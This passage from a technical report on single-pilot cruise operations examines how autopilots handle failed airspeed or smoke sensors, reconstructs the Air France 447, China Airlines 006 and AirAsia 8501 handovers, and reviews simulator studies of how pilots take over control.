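When its sensors disagree, the automation's simplest response is to disconnect and hand control to the pilot. This stops it from acting on false data, and the alarm alerts the pilot. A pilot can also use evidence that the autopilot lacks, such as a thud from the nose or ice on the windscreen wipers. But the pilot takes over when the instruments are least reliable. Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after a handover of this kind. If the pilot is resting or blinded by smoke, disconnecting may leave nobody in control. Rutten and colleagues therefore argue that aircraft flown by one pilot in cruise need more robust sensors and autopilots than today's standard, with at least basic functions always available.

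The autopilot could instead hold a known pitch and thrust. For a given weight and configuration, these produce a roughly predictable speed, and the aircraft measures its pitch with inertial sensors that don't depend on the airflow. This is a sensible way to gain time in a steady cruise. It works less well if the aircraft is already too slow, has ice adding drag, or has to descend or avoid something.

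A computer can also estimate the missing speed. In steady flight the wing has to produce a known amount of lift, so the angle of attack indicates how fast the aircraft must be flying. In simplified form:

V = √(2nW ÷ (ρ₀SC))

V is the airspeed, n is the load factor (1 in level flight), W is the weight, ρ₀ is the standard density of air at sea level, S is the wing area and C is the lift coefficient, which the computer derives from the angle of attack. Because of the square root, a small percentage error in the weight or lift coefficient causes an error about half as large in the estimate. If the crew entered a weight 4% too high, the estimate would be about 2% too high, or 5 knots at 250 knots. If the lift coefficient were 10% too high, the estimate would be about 12 knots too low at the same speed. The estimate does not depend on the pitot probes, but it would fail if the same ice or impact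 also affected the angle-of-attack sensors.

The last possibility is to ask the pilot which source to use. Pilots often handle faults that have no written procedure. Neogi and colleagues cite research on major incidents in which pilots may have prevented a catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of those incidents, and more than 45% of the malfunctions had no defined checklist or procedure. However, a pilot who has just woken up, or who can see only one display, may choose the wrong source. A question such as "Which airspeed is correct?" also has no right answer if all the readings are wrong.

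### An autopilot that keeps flying without airspeed

Airbus has used estimated speeds for some time. In 2006 it told FlightGlobal that the air data system on the A330 and A340 had sometimes failed to isolate faulty information. Its first backup was a scale with red and green bands based on the angle of attack, and pilots were told to "fly the green". They could use the scale only below 25,000 feet.

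A newer version calculates a speed in knots. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes it as part of an upgrade for the A320 family, A330 and A380. Before the upgrade, the autopilot and autothrust needed at least two independent airspeeds that agreed. Afterwards they can stay engaged with less:

| Speed data left | What the autopilot and autothrust can do |
|---|---|
| One air data source, checked against the estimate | Both stay available, including for a basic instrument approach, but not for an automatic landing |
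| Only the estimate | Both stay available, but the pilot has to select targets such as heading and altitude; no automatic landing |
| No air data and no estimate | With flaps and landing gear up, the autopilot holds only level flight and heading, and the autothrust keeps the speed near the middle of the safe range |

The estimate is accurate to within 15 knots, so the display puts a line through its last digit. Pilots can switch the estimate off again, because ice in a pitot probe often clears. The method in the last row of the table is a good way to keep an aircraft steady while a resting pilot returns. But it can't make the aircraft descend after a loss of cabin pressure or divert because of smoke, so it only postpones the handover in those emergencies.

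By early 2026, 52% of the A320 family, 25% of A330s and 91% of A380s had the more robust autopilot, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026). The digital backup speed was less common, on 31% of the A320 family and 11% of A330s. Airbus says the upgrade has reduced autopilot losses after system failures by 70%. That figure also covers failures of the flight management system and landing gear sensors, and it does not measure how often the autopilot has kept flying safely on an estimated speed.

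### Why a crew disconnected an autopilot that was still working

An accident-free flight shows how pilots can lose confidence in such a design. On 28 May 2023, an Air France A350 was returning to Osaka with weather radar faults when its radome, the radar cover in its nose, collapsed at about 30,000 feet. The BEA, France's accident investigator, concluded that an earlier bird strike had very probably weakened the radome. The collapsed radome disturbed the airflow around several probes.

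The A350 compares five sources of airspeed: three main air data units, the standby instruments and a backup calculated without pitot probes. It rejects a source that strays too far from a reference value but can use that source again if the readings recover. During the flight, the system changed the source on the captain's display 13 times. It never lost more than three of the five sources at once, and the autopilot remained available.

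The crew kept the autopilot engaged for most of the flight. At 6,000 feet, the flaps extended and the speeds on the two displays fell by about 30 and 20 knots within seconds. The autopilot lowered the nose and added thrust to hold altitude. The pilots no longer trusted the displayed speeds, so they disconnected the autopilot and autothrust and flew by hand to a safe landing.

The crew knew that the system could switch sources but not how it worked. In the simulator they had practised clean, permanent failures, but not speed readings that came and went. The flight manual wrongly stated that the flight controls would not reuse a rejected source after it recovered. The crew later said that a display showing that the system was reconfiguring would have reassured them.

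Flying by hand was also difficult. The pilots had trouble finding the table of pitch and thrust settings, and its values for their approach stopped at 210 tonnes. The aircraft weighed 248 tonnes, so they had to extrapolate. Four experienced pilots could manage this, but it would have been much harder for one. The BEA found that the crew could have flown the approach with the automation engaged and recommended keeping it on in less favourable conditions.

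The A350 also has a switch that lets pilots choose the backup speed, but it changes only their display, and the autopilot may continue to use another source. Any design that has the pilot choose which sensor to trust should apply that choice to both the display and the autopilot, or show clearly that it hasn't.

Differences between aircraft make this more confusing. The BEA says the A350 loses its autopilot when only the backup speed remains, but Airbus describes upgraded aircraft that keep it. All four pilots were also qualified on the A330, whose procedure at the time required pilots to fly by hand for the rest of the flight. Airlines with partly upgraded fleets should tell pilots before each flight which version they will be flying.

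The automation should usually stay engaged if the remaining data support it, using the most capable mode it can still fly safely. It should tell the pilot what it has lost, what it still controls and which data source it is using. Disconnecting at once makes more sense when the automation is moving the aircraft away from a safe path and a pilot is ready to take over.

### False smoke warnings

Smoke detectors pose a different voting problem, because real fires are rare and many harmless things resemble smoke. Dust, condensation and moisture from fruit or live animals can set off a detector in a cargo hold. FAA researchers who counted cargo-compartment alarms on US aircraft up to 1999 found roughly 200 false alarms for each real case.

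Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more fires. Suppose that each detector misses 5% of fires and gives a false alarm on one flight in 10,000, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Fires missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector sets off the alarm | 0.25% | About 1 flight in 5,000 |
| Both detectors must agree | 9.75% | 1 flight in 100 million |

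The last figure is far too optimistic, because fog in the hold can reach both detectors. If that happened on one flight in 20,000, requiring both detectors to agree would only halve the false-alarm rate of a single detector. Adding a different type of sensor, such as one for heat or carbon monoxide, would help more than adding another smoke detector. But a cool or smouldering fire may not trigger a heat sensor, so the automation should not cancel a smoke warning just because the heat sensor hasn't gone off.

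Rutten and colleagues argue that aircraft flown by one pilot in cruise need a quick, automatic response to fires in the cargo hold and the electronics (avionics) bay. The automation could wake the resting pilot and prepare a diversion straight away, since a pilot can easily undo both. Discharging an extinguisher is irreversible, but even with 200 false alarms for each real one, a wasted extinguisher is a much smaller loss than an uncontrolled fire. Cutting electrical power calls for more caution, because it may disable the autopilot.

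### Smoke without a warning, and fires that damage the data

No smoke detector covered the space where the fire on Swissair 111 was burning, and a detector in the cargo hold provides almost no evidence about a wire above the cockpit ceiling. Software that counted each silent detector as a vote against a fire would have strengthened the crew's mistaken belief that the air conditioning was to blame.

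The automation should treat a crew's report of smoke as a sensor reading and not let silent detectors override it. The simplest way to report smoke is with a button marked "smoke", which the pilot can press without diagnosing the source. The software could then plan a landing while the pilots continue to investigate.

A fire can also damage several sources of data at once, even if the sensors are far apart, because their wires may run through the same bundle or their computers may share a power supply. A severed wire often produces no signal, which a computer can recognise. But a short circuit may produce a plausible false value, and two such values could outvote a good one.

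The timing of failures can help to reveal a common cause. On Swissair 111, the aircraft lost another electrical supply 57 seconds after Autopilot 2 disconnected. Suppose that an aircraft has 100 systems, each of which fails at random once in 10,000 hours. The chance that any of them will fail in a given minute is:

100 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1 in 6,000

If two apparently unrelated failures occur within a minute and someone reports smoke, the failures are much more likely to have one cause than two. The automation should then stop assuming that the reading most sensors agree on is correct. It should give more weight to sources with separate wiring and power, such as battery-powered standby instruments, and warn the pilot that the automation may soon be unable to fly the aircraft.

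### What changes when the system has learned from data

A machine-learned system could combine many weak signs of a sensor fault in ways that engineers would find hard to write as rules. It might learn that a certain mixture of vibration, engine power and falling airspeed usually means ice. But it can produce a high-confidence answer in a situation unlike any in its training data.

A network trained to classify airspeed faults as "ice", "blocked probe" or "electrical fault" may produce scores that always add up to 100%, as many classifiers do. If the real cause were a collapsed radome, the network would still divide the 100% among those three causes, and might give 97% to ice. That score only compares ice with the other two causes, so it does not mean that ice is 97% likely.

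Developers can add a separate monitor that checks whether the inputs resemble the training data. The simplest version only checks whether each measurement lies within the range found in that data, so it misses unusual combinations. An airspeed of 180 knots and an angle of attack of 2 degrees may each be normal, but a heavy aircraft in level flight could not have both. A physical model like the speed estimate above can catch that contradiction.

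Other monitors measure how far a new input is from the training examples in the network's internal representation, or check whether several separately trained networks disagree. But networks trained on the same incomplete data may all make the same mistake, as identical probes do in ice. Another approach is to train a model to estimate how probable an input is, but this can fail badly. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind found that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the kind of photographs they were trained on.

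Neogi and colleagues describe an experiment with a learning system that helped to handle disagreeing sensors during the landing of an electric aircraft. The software compared position data from satellite navigation, a laser sensor and an inertial unit. It learned how large an error had to be before a pilot wanted an alert, and also used this preference to help decide when to disable a sensor. The learned values settled after about 35 of 50 trials, but they depended on the starting values, and a script stood in for the pilot. False alarms fell when the software could learn different tolerances for different phases of flight.

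A pilot's preference is a questionable basis for rejecting a sensor, because a pilot who finds alerts annoying could train the software not to report a real fault. The researchers used formal methods, which check a model of the system mathematically, to prove that it still met its requirements. Fixed requirements like these are a good safeguard if they cover the dangerous case.

When a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, it can switch from the learned system to a simpler, rule-based one. Emergencies are rare in training data, so the switch is most likely to happen when the pilot is already busy with smoke or a failed sensor. If the simpler system depends on the same damaged probes, it may also disconnect, and the pilot will face two changes of control. Developers should test the monitor, the fallback and the pilot's alert together, using faults they kept out of the training data.

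## Accidents in which pilots received control without warning

Conventional, rule-based autopilots have already left pilots to fly a hard-to-control aircraft at short notice, and investigators have reconstructed some of these handovers almost second by second. On Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed probes. On China Airlines Flight 006, the captain disconnected it himself, unaware that it had reached its limit. On Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, it disconnected after someone in the cockpit apparently cut the power to two computers.

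### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. Of the two co-pilots at the controls, the pilot flying had 2,936 flying hours and the pilot monitoring had 6,547. They had warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence.

The sequence below comes from the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), with times counted from when the autopilot disconnected.

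Ice crystals had probably entered the probes faster than the heaters could clear them. Crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, so a pilot sees no ice building up, and the blockage usually clears within a minute or two. Two of the three speed readings fell sharply within about a second, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight control computers also switched from normal law to alternate law, a different set of rules for turning sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The switch removed the protection that keeps an A330 from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, and it changed how the aircraft responded in roll.

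The monitoring function that triggered this change was called "PITOT PROBE", so the computers had in effect located the fault. The crew got an alarm and a growing list of lost functions, but no message named the probes. They needed to know that the airspeeds were false, that the aircraft was still flying normally, and that they should hold a steady pitch and thrust.

The pilot flying immediately said "I have the controls". A gust had rolled the aircraft to the right, and he moved the stick left and back. At three seconds the autothrust also disconnected, locking the thrust at its last value. According to a later simulation, if he had done nothing, the aircraft would have rolled gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. His inputs raised the nose to 11 degrees.

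A stall warning sounded at five seconds and at eight, for less than a second each time. In cruise at Mach 0.8, an A330 flies only about 1.5 degrees below the angle of attack that triggers this warning, so a small pull on the stick in turbulence can set it off. The warning should have lasted longer, but its threshold depends on Mach number, and the blocked probes probably lowered the measured Mach so much that the threshold rose to about ten degrees. The pilots needed to know that their margin was thin and that climbing was reducing it, but they heard only two brief, puzzling alerts.

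At 11 seconds the pilot monitoring correctly said "we've lost the speeds" and mentioned the alternate law. The crew should then have followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is to switch off the automatic systems and set pitch and thrust from a table, but neither pilot called for it. The pilot monitoring began reading out messages from the central display in no clear order.

Meanwhile, the flight directors, crossbars on each pilot's main display that show which way to steer, kept disappearing and returning. They vanish when the computers lack two valid sources of air data and return automatically when two agree again. Between 21 and 31 seconds, the bars indicated a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and from 42 seconds they indicated 1,400 feet per minute for most of the next minute. The aircraft was already near its maximum recommended altitude and could not have sustained either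 climb for long. Nobody knows whether the pilot was following the bars, but one who trusted them would have kept the nose too high.

The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend, and the pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat. At 31 seconds the left-hand speed display recovered and showed 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before the climb. At 46 seconds the stall warning returned and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up, when he needed to lower it.

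After about a minute, all three airspeed displays were working and showed 185 knots. The fault that had caused the handover was over, but the crew got no message saying so, and the aircraft was now in a stall.

At 92 seconds the pilot monitoring said "controls to the left" and took priority over the other sidestick. The pilot flying took it back almost at once without announcing it. The two sticks on an Airbus don't move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. When the captain returned five seconds later, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. He had come back less than a minute after his colleague first called him, and few pilots resting under eMCO would get back to their seats that quickly.

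Around the time the captain came in, the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. To prevent false alarms, the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings if all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and this silenced the warning. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to bring the problem back. Near the end both pilots moved their sticks at once, and the pilot flying said "go ahead you have the controls". The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

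### China Airlines 006

The autopilot on China Airlines 006 kept control for too long, whereas the one on Flight 447 gave up control while the aircraft was still close to level. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) traces the accident to 10:11 on 19 February 1985, when the outermost engine on the right wing failed to speed up with the other three. The engine flamed out a minute and a half later, and the uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The proper remedy is to use the rudder, but the autopilot could not move it, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further left.

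| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At or near the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left; captain disconnects the autopilot | 64° right |

The autopilot was at or near its limit for 67 seconds without any alert to the crew. The control wheel was turning in front of the captain, but pilots don't normally include it when they scan their instruments. He was watching the falling airspeed and did not notice the bank shown on the adjacent attitude indicator until he disconnected the autopilot. He disconnected it only to lower the nose faster.

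The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, pitching as much as 69 degrees nose-down. The captain and first officer thought their attitude indicators had failed, though the NTSB found no evidence of this and concluded that the pilots were disoriented. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously injured.

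An alert when the autopilot had turned the control wheel 20 degrees, about 87% of its limit, would have given the captain around 100 seconds to trim the rudder before he disconnected the autopilot. The manual told pilots to trim the rudder after an engine failure and to hold the controls firmly when disconnecting the autopilot. An autopilot that stays engaged through a fault therefore needs to show how much control it has left, or the pilot may take over an aircraft that has already begun to roll.

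### Indonesia AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014, an Airbus A320 with 162 people aboard was cruising at 32,000 feet on its way from Surabaya to Singapore. According to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigator, the KNKT, a cracked solder joint kept causing faults in the system that limits rudder movement. The fault had appeared 23 times in the previous year. On this flight the warning came up three times, and each time the crew followed the procedure on the screen.

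The data recorded for the fourth warning, unlike the data for the first three, matched the pattern produced by resetting the circuit breakers of the two flight augmentation computers, which control the rudder limiter among other things. Three days earlier, the captain had watched an engineer do this on the ground to clear the same fault.

An A320 needs at least one working flight augmentation computer for its autopilot and autothrust. When Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501 lost both computers, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The rudder had moved about two degrees, and the aircraft began rolling to the left. Neither pilot moved a sidestick for nine seconds, and the bank reached 54 degrees. The first officer, who was flying, then pulled back on his stick, and the aircraft climbed steeply and stalled. The captain called out "pull down",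 which was contradictory because pulling the stick raises the nose. The two pilots made opposing inputs for part of the descent, and the crash killed everyone on board.

Following a smoke checklist can similarly disconnect the autopilot, but the crew can find out beforehand what each step switches off. The Swissair captain's rule of announcing such losses before they happen would have suited this cockpit too. If the pilots had known the autopilot was about to disconnect, one of them could have had a hand on the stick.

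### Signs of an unstructured takeover

Five features stand out in these accidents: the pilot gets no advance notice; the pilot is given no reason for the change; the aircraft is already out of trim (so that it turns, climbs or dives unless somebody holds the controls) or close to a limit such as a stall; many alerts arrive together; and the crew are unsure who is flying.

| Sign | Air France 447 | China Airlines 006 | Indonesia AirAsia 8501 |
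|---|---|---|---|
| No advance notice | Yes | Partly: the captain chose the moment, but no alert showed that the autopilot had reached its limit | Partly: a crew action apparently caused it, but the pilots seem not to have expected the result |
| No stated reason | Yes: messages listed the lost functions, not the blocked probes | Yes: nothing explained why the aircraft was rolling | Partly: messages named the failed computers |
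| Out of trim or near a limit | Near the stall warning, but almost level | Yes: banked 64° | Yes: the offset rudder was rolling the aircraft |
| Many simultaneous alerts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Doubt about who was flying | Yes, from 92 seconds | No | Yes, once both pilots were using their sticks |

Counting the signs is a poor way to rate a handover. China Airlines 006 had fewer than Air France 447, yet its captain received the aircraft in a far worse state. The lack of alerts added to his difficulty. Sellen and Horvitz recommend that automated systems alert people to a problem at the right time and tell them how to intervene. The autopilot on the China Airlines 747 did neither. The Air France A330 produced plenty of alerts, but they gave the crew little help in choosing what to do.

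Some signs are also easier for a designer to remove than others. Software can nearly always give a reason and show what it was doing with the controls, but it can't always give notice, because a sensor may fail within a second. If notice is impossible, the other four signs matter more.

### Were these failures of airmanship?

The NTSB's report on China Airlines 006 said that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". That finding deserved a recommendation about the equipment, but the report made no new recommendations. It gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and it also found that he had relied too much on the autopilot. It pointed out that he had had more than three minutes to react. The NTSB largely took the view that a good crew would have coped however control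 reached them, which is reasonable to argue because airline pilots are supposed to be able to fly without an autopilot.

The BEA described the loss of Flight 447 as a chain of events that began with the blocked probes, followed by control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and they never recognised the stall. The BEA made 41 recommendations on training, cockpit design, certification and rescue. In Indonesia, the KNKT blamed the solder joint, maintenance that had let the fault recur, the resetting of the breakers, and the crew's inability to control the aircraft in alternate law.

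Some of the pilots had trained for the kind of failure they faced. The captain of China Airlines 006 had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training on the 747. All three pilots of Air France 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the season before the accident, but the co-pilots had never practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. The AirAsia pilots had not done upset-recovery training on the A320. Airbus had stated in its training manual that the aircraft's protections made this training unnecessary, but the handover removed those protections.

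Both training and equipment changed after Flight 447. European regulators required airlines to replace the type of probe the aircraft had carried. Manufacturers rewrote the stall drill so that pilots lower the nose before adding thrust, and regulators in Europe and the United States made upset recovery training compulsory for airline pilots. Training alone would not have changed the flight directors or the silent stall warning. Airbus' upgraded autopilots, which can keep flying on an estimated speed, prevent some of these handovers.

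### Similar failures that ended safely

The BEA asked whether another crew in the same situation would have responded the same way. It had some evidence from its study of 13 other occasions on which A330s and A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected by itself every time. In 12 cases the control law changed to alternate for the rest of the flight, and in nine the stall warning sounded. All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelopes. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents, and every crew eventually got the autopilot back.

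These crews mostly kept a normal cruise attitude or descended, unlike the pilots of Flight 447. But nothing in the records or the pilots' accounts indicated that any of them had carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure or its memory items, and four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. In a wider set of 17 crew accounts, many pilots had thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. Failing to use the procedure and doubting the warning were common reactions, so they are poor evidence of unusually bad airmanship.

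Holding the nose up was much rarer, though it had happened before. In November 2003, both pilots of an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM pulled back on their sticks when the autopilot disconnected after at least two probes had iced up. When the stall warnings sounded, they pushed the sticks hard forward. For four minutes the forces on the aircraft swung between almost twice normal gravity and slightly less than zero, but its altitude changed by less than 600 feet. The BEA left this flight out of the 13 because there was no crew report.

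These flights landed safely, but a survey that recorded only that outcome would miss some of the risks. Seven crews re-engaged an autopilot during the event, and in two of those cases the two speed readings that agreed were both wrong. On two flights the autothrust never disconnected, and engine speed swung between 48% and 100%.

The engine that lost thrust on China Airlines 006 had also done so at high altitude on two flights in the four days before the accident. Those crews restarted it at 30,000 and 28,000 feet and continued to their destinations.

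Accidents alone can't show how often abrupt handovers end badly, because investigators study nearly every crash and hear about only some of the recoveries. The 13 safe flights can't supply the rate either. Suppose they were a random sample of such failures, and let p be the chance that one ends in a crash. The chance of seeing no crashes in 13 is then:

(1 − p)¹³

If the probability of a crash were about 0.21 per flight, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no crashes in 13 flights. A perfect record over 13 flights is therefore compatible with a crash rate of up to about one in five. The true rate is probably much lower, because quiet recoveries go unnoticed far more often than crashes do. To measure it, airlines would have to search the flight data from ordinary operations for every unexpected disconnection, including those that pilots did not report.

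## How well pilots take over in experiments

Simulators can supply some of the evidence that accident reports lack. Researchers can give many pilots the same failure and change one thing at a time, such as whether the pilots expect it or have just woken up. But a simulator can't frighten people as a real fire would, and pilots who volunteer for an experiment know that something will probably go wrong. The automation in these experiments is conventional and rule-based, apart from the AI advisers described towards the end.

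### The hardest tasks with the least practice

Bainbridge described the basic problem in a 1983 paper. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave people the rest, including handling failures of the automation. These are the hardest tasks, and people have the least practice at them because the automation does the routine work that used to keep their skills fresh. She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in training.

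A pilot watching an autopilot may lose track of the flight within minutes. The pilot's skills may also have faded over months or years.

Psychologists call a person without that up-to-date picture "out of the loop". Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the effect in 1995, using a navigation task far simpler than flying. A rule-based computer adviser helped people make decisions and then failed. Those who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well than those who had worked by hand, and people with a poorer understanding took longer to decide after the failure. The effect was smaller with partial automation, which left more of the decision-making to people. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working things out to passively watching. If the same is true in a cockpit, an AI copilot that asks the pilot to choose between options should leave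 the pilot better prepared than one that only asks for approval, which pilots soon give out of habit.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots' skills had faded by asking 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

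Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found a greater decline in hand-flying itself than Casner did. In their 2016 study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a simulator approach by hand, without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. The two studies are compatible, since a pilot can lose some precision and still fly acceptably. Casner's finding about thinking matters more for handovers. After an autopilot disconnects because its sensors disagree, the pilot can probably keep the aircraft roughly level but may struggle to work out which instrument is wrong.

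### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex that makes people flinch and tense up at a loud bang or alarm, and it can disrupt their thinking for a few seconds. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expected. It can last much longer, because the person needs a new explanation before they can choose what to do. An autopilot that disconnects with a loud warning can cause both.

Casner and colleagues (2013) tested how surprise affects drills that pilots already know by giving 18 airline pilots three emergencies that appear in every round of recurrent training. The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when the emergencies came in the usual training format, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A good result in a scheduled simulator check is therefore weak evidence that a pilot will recognise the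 same failure on an ordinary flight.

Annemarie Landman and colleagues found something similar in 2017 with aerodynamic stalls. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. More of them departed from the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. In a second experiment the following year, ten pilots practised with varied, unpredictable faults and another ten with predictable ones. The first group coped better with a new, unexpected fault.

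These experiments probably underestimate the problem, because even a "surprised" participant is sitting upright in a simulator and expecting some kind of test. The results also suggest that training can help if pilots don't know what is coming. If an airline rehearsed the failure of an AI copilot at the same point in every session, its pilots would mostly learn to expect it then.

### What happens when the second pilot is missing

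In a NASA and FAA study reported in 2017, Randall Bailey and colleagues tested how much the second pilot contributes. Thirty-six airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator through normal flights and system failures, including unreliable airspeed. Some flew as a normal pair, some with one pilot away from the controls for part of the flight, and some alone.

Pilots flying alone reported a significantly higher workload than pairs did, and rated safety and their own performance significantly worse. The pilots still overcame every failure in every crew arrangement. Supporters of smaller crews can reasonably cite that result, but 36 pilots are far too few to reveal a rare loss of control, and the lone pilots did not have to cope with smoke in their eyes. The simulator also had the equipment of a current two-pilot aircraft, so the experiment provides little evidence about a cockpit with better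 support for one person.

### First officers woken before an engine fire

The EASA-commissioned study of extended minimum-crew operations included two simulator experiments, and in one of them the resting pilots actually slept. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes that experiment, in which five crews flew an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. At half past six each captain began flying alone, while the first officer went to sleep in the other cockpit seat, with electrodes on the side of the face to record sleep.

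In three crews, the first officer's rest ended early. After 67 minutes, a controller announced that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. The two first officers whose sleep recordings worked had slept for 38 minutes on average and had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started. The other two crews completed a planned rest period of two and a half hours, including 20 minutes for the first officer to wake up properly. Their engine caught fire 40 minutes after that period ended.

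| Average time from fire warning to action | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed the engine's fire button | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| Released the first extinguisher | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Released the second extinguisher | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Cleared the fire warning | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The crews whose rest was interrupted released the extinguishers almost as quickly as the others. They took 3.8 minutes longer to clear the warning, mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes; without that crew, the gap was 1.3 minutes. Fischer and colleagues do not consider clearing the warning, the last step, time-critical. They doubt that sleep inertia (impairment just after waking) caused the delay, because the crews had completed the earlier steps on time.

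However, the experiment was too small to find a difference, so describing the result as "no difference" is generous. Five crews can be divided into a group of three and a group of two in only ten ways. Even if all three interrupted crews had been slower than both of the others, that order would occur by chance one time in ten, so no ranking of the crews could have met the usual significance standard of one in twenty. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions, but in ten months of recruiting they found only five willing to take part, so they ran no significance tests.

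One of the three first officers whose rest was interrupted did not feel fit to act. His captain did both pilots' tasks and checked his own work as well as he could. He put out the fire, but it took more effort. One passage of the report places this crew in the other group, but that group had only two crews and the passage refers to three. If the three first officers were a random sample, the share of pilots who would feel unfit could be from under 1% to about 90%.

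The test was also fairly easy for a sleepy pilot. Both first officers whose sleep was recorded woke from light sleep, in the morning. Waking from deep sleep, or in the middle of the body's night, would probably leave a pilot groggier. An engine fire is loud and unmistakable, and its drill is familiar. Sleep inertia also tends to affect accuracy more than speed, and the experiment mainly measured speed. The crews did have to choose a diversion airport when no option was ideal, which is much closer to the kind of judgement that sleep inertia might impair. But the researchers did not analyse those decisions, because that would have required many more crews.

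### The pilot who stays awake

Four of the five captains reported high levels of fatigue while they were flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One captain suggested that after a long time alone, the pilot flying might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the colleague who had just woken up.

Part of the fatigue came from the design of the experiment. The captains had slept little and could not have the coffee, sugary drinks or food they would normally use to stay alert. No crew flew the same route with both pilots awake, so the experiment cannot show how much of the fatigue came from being alone. But a rest plan that leaves one pilot groggy and the other exhausted would give the automation no fully alert pilot to hand control to.

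Crews whose rest was interrupted also said it was hard to become a team again. The first officer was still waking up and had not been following the flight for over an hour. One captain worked more slowly to give his colleague time to wake up, and later wondered whether that had been safe. The timings in the table don't capture this problem, because two pilots can each press the right button on time without sharing the same understanding of the emergency. Crews in this experiment had no set procedure for briefing the returning pilot, and a good one might remove some of the difficulty.

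### Captains called back to an A350

The second experiment tested decision-making. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports on nine crews who each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. Instead of sleeping, the captains waited in a briefing room or coffee bar and came back within a few minutes of being called. To represent sleep inertia, the procedure barred them from touching the controls or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

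In one scenario, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, recovered and then became critically ill. Meanwhile the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. In the other scenario, one hydraulic system overheated, and when the captain got back to the seat, a second system began to lose fluid. The pilot flying had to work through both failures alone.

The pilots flying rated their mental workload on a scale from zero to ten. While they were alone, the median rating was 3.0 in the medical scenario and 7.9 in the hydraulic one. For the hydraulic failures, two pilots gave a ten and two gave a zero, so a system designed for the typical pilot will overload some of the others.

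The autopilot kept working throughout the hydraulic failures, and pilots said flying by hand would have made the task really hard. Some thought it would also have been much harder in an older aircraft such as an A330. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure. He noticed only because the disconnection set off another alert, and he blamed his workload for it. A second pilot in the cockpit might also have caught the mistake.

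The crews had more problems with decisions than with handling the systems. On eight of the 18 flights, the pilot flying chose a diversion without waiting for the captain to return and recover. On four of those eight, the crew later changed the airport. One pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and realised his mistake only while explaining the plan to the captain. This case gives some support for having two pilots, although one of the returning captains also chose Lisbon at first, having missed an official notice about the airport.

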